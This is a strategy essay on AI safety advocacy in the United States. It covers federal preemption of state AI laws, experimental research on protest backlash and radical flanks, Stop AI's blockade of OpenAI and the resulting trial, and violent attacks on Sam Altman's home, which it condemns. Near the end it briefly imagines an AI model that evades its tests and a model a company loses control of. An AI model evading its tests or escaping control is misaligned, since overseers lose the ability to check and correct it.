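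The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was instrumental in stopping it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

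Opposition to preemption was less firm than the margin suggests. Within five months Trump and House Republican leaders were trying to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill. *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, quotes the consumer group Public Citizen, which listed the idea's earlier opponents as Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and child protection groups. AI safety advocates were a small part of that alliance and deserve little of the credit for its win.

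After the defence bill attempt also failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and agencies were slow to carry out much of this one. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that steps including the Commerce Department's list of offending state laws had stalled in the spring of 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already preempt laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

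Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, so the threat did not stop New York, but Colorado retreated while facing a federal lawsuit. A lawsuit can weaken a state law even without a ruling if officials would rather amend the law than pay to defend it and risk losing.

### How the White House narrowed its demand

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for preempting state AI laws. It would let states protect children, punish fraud, enforce general consumer laws and decide where data centers go. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

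This proposal is narrower than the 2025 moratorium but more dangerous for AI safety advocates. Many of the groups that defeated the moratorium cared mainly about children or consumers, and the framework protects much of what they wanted. But it would remove rules on how companies build and test models. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, Republican leaders were also considering attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, which would have given child protection groups a reason to support preemption.

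Fiefia opposes broad preemption and wants states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Advocates who rely on allies like him need to find out in advance whether those allies would still oppose a bill that preempted only frontier safety laws.

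In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it offered advocates a requirement that large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). No state had managed to require such audits. Lawyers cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) thought the draft's rules for developers drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

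The offer suggests that state laws gave advocates some bargaining power. Companies want uniform rules, so state laws give them a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption. But the audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, partly because they expected companies to use it in court against other state laws.

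Congress had still not preempted state AI laws by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite of 19 November would make the federal duties a minimum that states could add to.

With a federal floor, somebody would have to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. Suppose federal law required audits every six months and incident reports within 72 hours, while a state required yearly audits and reports within 24 hours. A court could find the state law more protective, less protective, or more protective only on incident reporting. Advocates should ask for a clause requiring each duty to be compared separately, so that the state's weaker audit rule would not invalidate its stricter reporting rule.

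### Why blocking takes less power than passing

Suppose a preemption bill has to pass four stages, such as a House committee, the House floor, the Senate and the president, and has a 70% chance at each. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Its opponents would stop it about three times out of four, even though they are more likely to lose than win at each stage.

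The Senate's rules make blocking easier still, because a preemption bill needs 60 votes. Even if all 44 Republicans in the next Senate supported one, it would also need 16 Democrats.

The 2025 moratorium was more dangerous partly because Republicans had put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate rather than 60 votes. Must-pass bills carry a similar risk, because a senator who dislikes one clause may not want to block the defence budget over it. Republicans keep their majorities in both chambers until early January, so advocates still have to read the year-end bills closely.

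Advocates have to block every attempt at federal preemption, however, because it only needs to pass once. If each attempt has a 25% chance, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is about 68%. Repealing it would then require a new federal law, and the obstacles that had helped advocates block preemption would work against them. A movement that relies on blocking therefore needs people who will keep paying attention after several attempts.

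Blocking a hostile law also leaves existing law unchanged. In a state without AI rules, defeating preemption gives residents no new protection. Their legislature can still pass rules, but the value of that depends on whether it does.

### What state laws cannot reach

A state can do little about the race with China, Trump's main argument against regulation. California cannot negotiate a treaty or inspect a laboratory in Beijing. If it capped the use of AI to build more capable AI, as Newsom's advisers propose, developers could try to move the work to Texas or abroad. The cap might still delay that work, because laboratories, staff and computing contracts are slow to move, but it would not solve the prisoner's dilemma between companies in different countries.

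States are much better suited to requiring disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and audits than to imposing a pause. These requirements cost a developer far less than a pause would, so fewer companies would relocate to avoid them, and they produce information that other governments can use. Advocates who want an international pause can use state laws to develop the inspection methods it would need, but the pause itself will require action by national governments.

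Success in the states also gives opponents an argument for preemption. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, justified the March framework by pointing to a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". The complaint has some basis, since CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, though most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But preemption was on the agenda before SB 53 or the RAISE Act became law, so holding back in the states would not have stopped the industry from asking for it.

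Advocates can weaken the patchwork argument by copying bill text from state to state. A company that already files a safety plan in California can then send nearly the same document to New York. But the most cautious governor tends to set the standard for everyone, as happened when Hochul moved New York towards California's milder law. One state with a willing governor could go further, for instance by making SB 813's voluntary audits compulsory, while others keep to the common text until they see how well the audits work.

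## When escalation costs more than it gains

A movement that escalates against unwilling officials can end up weaker than if it had done nothing. The public may turn against it, police may arrest its members, officials may stop talking to its allies, or the movement may prove unable to carry out its threat.

In Luders's inequality, a public backlash raises C, the official's cost of conceding. A senator who votes for an audit bill a week after an unpopular blockade may seem to be rewarding the people who staged it. An empty threat lowers p, her estimate of the chance that the movement will hurt her if she refuses.

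These risks vary with the type of action. Lawful assertive action, such as a campaign to unseat a legislator, is routine for parties and lobbies. Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law without violence, usually expecting arrest. Violence means attacking people or their homes, or threatening to. Most experiments on backlash concern blockades, vandalism and violence, so they are weak evidence against electoral campaigns.

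### Disliking the protesters and rejecting the policy

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on "extreme" protest, meaning protest that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. The protests included blocked highways and vandalised property, for causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five, they also became less supportive of its central cause.

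*Activist's Dilemma*, a paper from Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that extreme protest reduced support for a movement largely regardless of whether people shared its politics. Conservatives, for example, liked an anti-abortion movement less after reading that its members had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Participants tended to see extreme protest as immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the movement and made them identify with it less. Activists may not expect this reaction. In a pilot survey of 121 of them, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they believed it would win popular support.

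More recent experiments on climate protest produced a different result. In one described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests reduced support for the activists who carried them out. But compared with moderate protests, they also made people in the study more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it.

The two results matter differently for an AI bill. A senator deciding on audits cares whether voters want audits, and voters can want them while disliking the people who chained a company's doors shut. But that dislike directly hurts a group that needs members and donations. A poll after a blockade should therefore measure opinions of the group, other AI safety groups and the policy separately.

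It is hard to predict which result AI protest would produce. Feinberg and his co-authors expect extreme protest to change few minds on questions people have argued about for decades. Compulsory audits of AI models are a newer question, so a badly chosen protest could reduce support for them more than it would reduce support for either side of the abortion debate.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on disruptive AI protest. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund from the research group Social Change Lab, says there is virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It proposes experiments comparing messages about harms such as job losses and extinction, with about 1,600 participants in eight groups. The results would help a campaign choose its messages, but they would not show whether it should use disruptive tactics.

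Ozden objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that these experiments show every participant a protest, whereas in real life few people hear about a quiet march. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches 2 million and wins over 0.5%. The march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000. But if the blockade puts off 0.5% of its audience instead, it loses 10,000 supporters. Wider coverage helps only if the protest wins over more of the people who hear about it than it puts off.

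### When radicals help moderates

A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's more extreme groups help or harm its moderate ones. Radicals may make moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look dangerous.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an activist group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

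Support for the moderate group was higher when the other group used radical tactics instead of peaceful ones. In the climate experiment, average support rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions rose from 49 to 53. In the animal rights experiment, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25. Both increases in support were small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation.

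In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Radical demands had little effect on support for the moderate group. This result suggests that a group calling for a permanent ban on AI would not make a group that wants audits look more moderate unless the group calling for the ban also used radical tactics.

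Simpson and colleagues found no harm to participants' wider views on climate policy or animal rights. This conflicts with the earlier experiments, perhaps because their participants had just read about a moderate group with the same cause. The design may also favour a positive result, because participants read about both groups within minutes and could easily compare them. Outside an experiment, opponents often try to blame moderates for what the radicals did.

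AI safety groups may be especially hard to tell apart. Stop AI, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race are separate organisations with different rules, but someone who sees news of a blockade may not remember which of them was responsible.

### What happened after real protests

Most of the recent field evidence comes from Britain. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and found that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Surveys around an earlier wave of protests in April 2022 found no loss of support for climate policies.

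Attention to the issue can also rise. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polling in which the share of British people who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 17% to 29% around Extinction Rebellion's protests of April 2019. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in such findings. A widely watched David Attenborough documentary on climate change also aired that month and may have contributed to the rise.

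A critic of this kind of research argues in *Protest movements* that survey participants may give the answers they think the researchers want. A control group does not solve the problem if people who saw the protest are more likely to do this.

Larger studies mostly find smaller effects. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that a single news article had weak effects on British readers. The researchers do not know whether such effects accumulate or fade. Public attitudes to the environment worsened overall during the period. *Social movements and public opinion in the United States* covers 14 movements between 2017 and 2022 and compares places with more and less protest. The protests produced much online activity but, except for the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's murder, had little effect on policy views or voting.

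Backlash may also fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* describes experiments on animal rights protest which found that disruptive actions, such as blockading KFC drive-throughs, temporarily lowered support for the cause. A group that stages a blockade every month might renew the backlash before it fades.

The evidence that violence loses votes is stronger. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. For the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, Wasow used rainfall to isolate their effect on votes, since rain keeps people off the streets whatever their politics. He estimated that violent protest moved white voters towards the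 Republicans by 1.5–7.9% that year, probably enough to decide the presidential election.

In Wasow's study, nonviolent protest had the most influence when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. The attacks showed the public the injustice the movement was protesting. AI safety advocates would struggle to reproduce this effect, because police removing someone from OpenAI's doorway does not show that AI models are dangerous.

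### Stop AI's blockade and its day in court

Stop AI practises civil disobedience and wants a permanent international ban on AI development. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Guido Reichstadter co-founded the group in 2024 and later held the hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that he had already held a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami in 2022.

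On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and locked the front door of an OpenAI office in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, and that they refused to move. Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, with four misdemeanours, including trespassing and interfering with a business.

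The defence tried to turn Kaufmyn's trial into a hearing on AI risk. An employee of the public defender's office walked on stage at an event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn. She argued necessity, meaning that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. The jury rejected this defence and convicted her on all four counts in June 2026, though the judge later dismissed the business interference charge on free speech grounds.

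The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She went to jail in August, and supporters called it the first imprisonment over an AI protest (NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*).

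Arrests sometimes strengthen a movement. Engler and Engler, in *How to make sure your disruptive protest helps your cause*, argue that the public reaction depends partly on how much disruption a protest causes and how much the protesters sacrifice. Disruption gets attention but annoys bystanders, and visible sacrifice can win back their sympathy. Their example is Columbia University, where pro-Palestinian protests had received limited coverage until April 2024. The university's president then had more than 100 students arrested, and within days similar protest camps had spread across the country.

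After Kaufmyn's conviction, only about 20 people came to the rally at City Hall where she announced her sentence. One supporter, an AI safety researcher, suggested that she might go down in history as the Rosa Parks of AI risk, but Stop AI had no group waiting to act comparable to the one Parks had. When police arrested Parks in Montgomery in 1955, local organisations were ready to start a bus boycott that thousands of people joined.

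The case therefore harmed Kaufmyn and had little effect on OpenAI. It brought some press coverage, and the jury heard a warning from Russell, a respected scientist. Stop AI has since begun to demonstrate at City Hall because, as Kaufmyn said of the legislators there, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". This is closer to the prescription's advice to target officials, but the city's supervisors have little power over how a company trains its models.

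Companies can also make activism riskier. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activism. Such monitoring could discourage even people who have only signed a petition or joined a lawful march.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its headquarters because someone formerly associated with Stop AI had reportedly expressed interest in physically harming its employees.

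The most serious case came at about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set the gate on fire. Police later found a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where they say he was threatening to burn down the building. IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document that opposed AI and named executives of AI companies. He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder and arson. When he appeared in court on 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, and the public learned more about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

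Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car passing the same house. Police arrested two people, but nobody has confirmed a connection between the attacks.

The main protest groups condemned the firebombing within days. Stop AI said it did not condone "any violence whatsoever" and that, as far as it knew, no one ever associated with the group had been involved, according to Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026). PauseAI, which uses only lawful and peaceful methods, had a harder time because the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier. The group said he had posted 34 messages and had no other role. A moderator had warned him about one of them, and PauseAI banned his account after the attack.

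The press still linked him to the group. An update in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) called him a likely "Pause AI follower", connecting peaceful advocates with an attacker whatever contrast readers might have drawn between them. An open organisation cannot entirely prevent such links, but it can publish its rules on violence in advance, enforce them and keep the records. One PauseAI moderator began deleting the suspect's messages as part of a routine ban but stopped after realising that investigators might need them.

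Violence is wrong whatever it achieves, and it also doesn't work as a sanction. No AI safety group controls a lone attacker, so none can promise officials or executives that conceding would make them safer.

PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make such attacks less likely, because frightened people with no legitimate outlet may act alone. If so, a movement that stopped all public activity to avoid backlash could increase the danger. The claim is plausible, but the suspect had access to a peaceful group and had received a warning from it.

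### Losing access and exposing weakness

Some AI safety advocates work mainly with officials and company staff, who share drafts and information with people they trust. Escalation by others can damage that trust. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that efforts to build a popular movement will harm AI safety policy work, partly because the founders will not be able to control the movement. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons for AI from protests against genetically modified crops, warns that confrontation could alienate allies inside AI companies. Losing their support would be a serious setback because those employees have more leverage than marchers do.

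Officials can also abandon a cause to distance themselves from its supporters. After the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, several Republican lawmakers who had planned to challenge the presidential election result voted to certify it instead. A blockade is nothing like that attack, but a Republican senator undecided about audits could use even a minor confrontation as a reason to drop the bill.

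The opposing argument is that a movement needs several kinds of group. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, names "strategic and tactical diversity" as a key lesson from the climate movement. Radical flank research gives this view some support, but it measures public opinion. Committee staff deal with advocates repeatedly and may care more about who can keep a promise than who looks moderate. Insiders can protect themselves by staying organisationally separate from groups that break the law and by telling officials plainly that they do not speak for those groups. Stop AI has made this separation easier by being openly hostile to other AI safety groups.

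Escalation can also reveal how weak a movement is. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a group can move thousands of votes in her district. A group that strong would fill a local square 80% of the time, and a weak one 10% of the time. The group announces a rally there and 20 people come. She should then lower her estimate to about 9%. If the group had not called the rally, her estimate would have stayed at 30%.

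Groups should therefore find out privately how many people will turn up before they announce anything. If 20 people will come, they will accomplish more in a meeting with the legislator's staff, where 20 informed constituents is a large number.

### Holding back as a strategy

A movement that holds back postpones confrontation while keeping its ability to act. The sociologist Verta Taylor (1989) called this "abeyance" in a study of the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s. Women had won the vote in 1920, and the political climate after the Second World War was hostile to further demands. The National Woman's Party survived as a small, centralised group of highly committed members who had known each other for years. It kept lobbying for the Equal Rights Amendment, and when a mass women's movement emerged in the 1960s, the party gave it experienced activists and an established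 goal.

The features that kept the party alive also kept it small. A close circle of veterans can preserve knowledge and friendships for decades, but it cannot threaten many legislators and may be slow to welcome newcomers with different priorities.

A surviving organisation also needs a proposal ready for when conditions change. The political scientist John Kingdon (1984) described policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems that demand attention, proposals that specialists have developed, and political events such as elections. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly. Officials then look for an existing proposal, because there is no time to develop a new one. In 1964, while Congress was debating the Civil Rights Act, the National Woman's Party lobbied for an amendment to add sex to the bill's ban on job discrimination, and the amendment passed.

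California's revival of SB 1047's shutdown requirement after the summer's AI incidents fits Kingdon's account. To prepare for the next opening, advocates could draft a short bill for each likely event, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent or a model that evades its tests. Each bill would need a sponsor, a cost estimate and answers to the industry's main objections. Advocates could also agree with allied groups beforehand on what they would give up, since the opportunity may pass while they argue.

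A bad period for winning policy is often a good time to recruit. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, distinguish opportunities to mobilise people from opportunities to change policy. American campaigners against nuclear weapons, for example, reached their widest audiences when the government was most hostile to them and least likely to adopt the policies they wanted. Leaders who mistake a surge of recruits for political influence may lead them into a confrontation the movement cannot win. They could instead train the recruits and record which districts they live in, so that the movement can pose an electoral threat later.

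Holding back can also weaken a movement, because members who joined out of alarm may leave if nothing happens, and donors may lose interest. But advocates need not hold back on every demand. In 2027 they could press hard for incident reporting, where the context is fairly favourable, while doing only preparatory work for a pause.

### Escalate now or wait?

The choice between escalating and waiting depends partly on how much a later victory would be worth. In this invented example, a movement wants a law that the officials now in office oppose:

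- If it escalates now, it has a 5% chance of winning.
- If it escalates and fails, the backlash leaves it with a 24% chance of winning later, under friendlier officials.
- If it waits, its later chance is 30%.

Count an early win as worth 1 and a later win as worth d, a fraction of that. Waiting is then worth 0.30d on average. Escalating is worth 0.05 for the chance of an early win, plus a 95% chance of failing now and having a 24% chance later:

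0.05 + 0.95 × 0.24d = 0.05 + 0.228d

Escalating is better when 0.05 + 0.228d > 0.30d, which means 0.05 > 0.072d, or d below about 0.69.

| Value of a later win (d) | Escalate now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.270 | Wait |
| 0.69 | 0.207 | 0.207 | About equal |
| 0.4 | 0.141 | 0.120 | Escalate |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.030 | Escalate |

For most causes, d is fairly high. A pension law that passes four years late still provides pensions from then on, though some people will have died without one. For AI, d depends on how fast the technology advances, because a law on training dangerous models is worth little if it passes after a company has trained one and lost control of it.

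Suppose the law has a chance h each year of becoming useless in this way, and otherwise keeps its full value. If the later opportunity comes after two years, roughly when the next president takes office, d is (1 − h)², and escalating is better if h is above about 17%. If it comes after four years, the threshold falls to about 9%.

Strategists who agree about politics can disagree about tactics because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. *Effective AI Outreach* argues that people should discount multi-year plans that assume artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most tasks) is at least five years away. It also raises the possibility that AGI will arrive while Trump is still president. Someone who finds that likely will see little reason to forgo a blockade to save the movement's strength for his successor, while someone who expects slower progress will think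 the blockade wastes public goodwill that the movement will need in 2029.

However, urgency alone does not justify escalation, because it does not improve the chance of winning now. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, escalating is better only when d is below about 0.16. Preparation also raises the value of waiting. If the chance of winning now is 5%, and drafting bills and recruiting members would raise the later chance from 30% to 35%, the threshold falls from 0.69 to about 0.41.

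The size of the backlash matters just as much. If a failed escalation lowers the chance of a later win only to 27%, escalating is better even when a later win is worth as much as an early one. Research on protest is not nearly precise enough to distinguish 24% from 27%, so two advocates with the same forecast for AI could reasonably disagree about a blockade. They should agree more easily on a lawful campaign against a vulnerable legislator, which would probably cause less backlash, provided that the movement can afford it and has enough voters in her district to make the threat credible.
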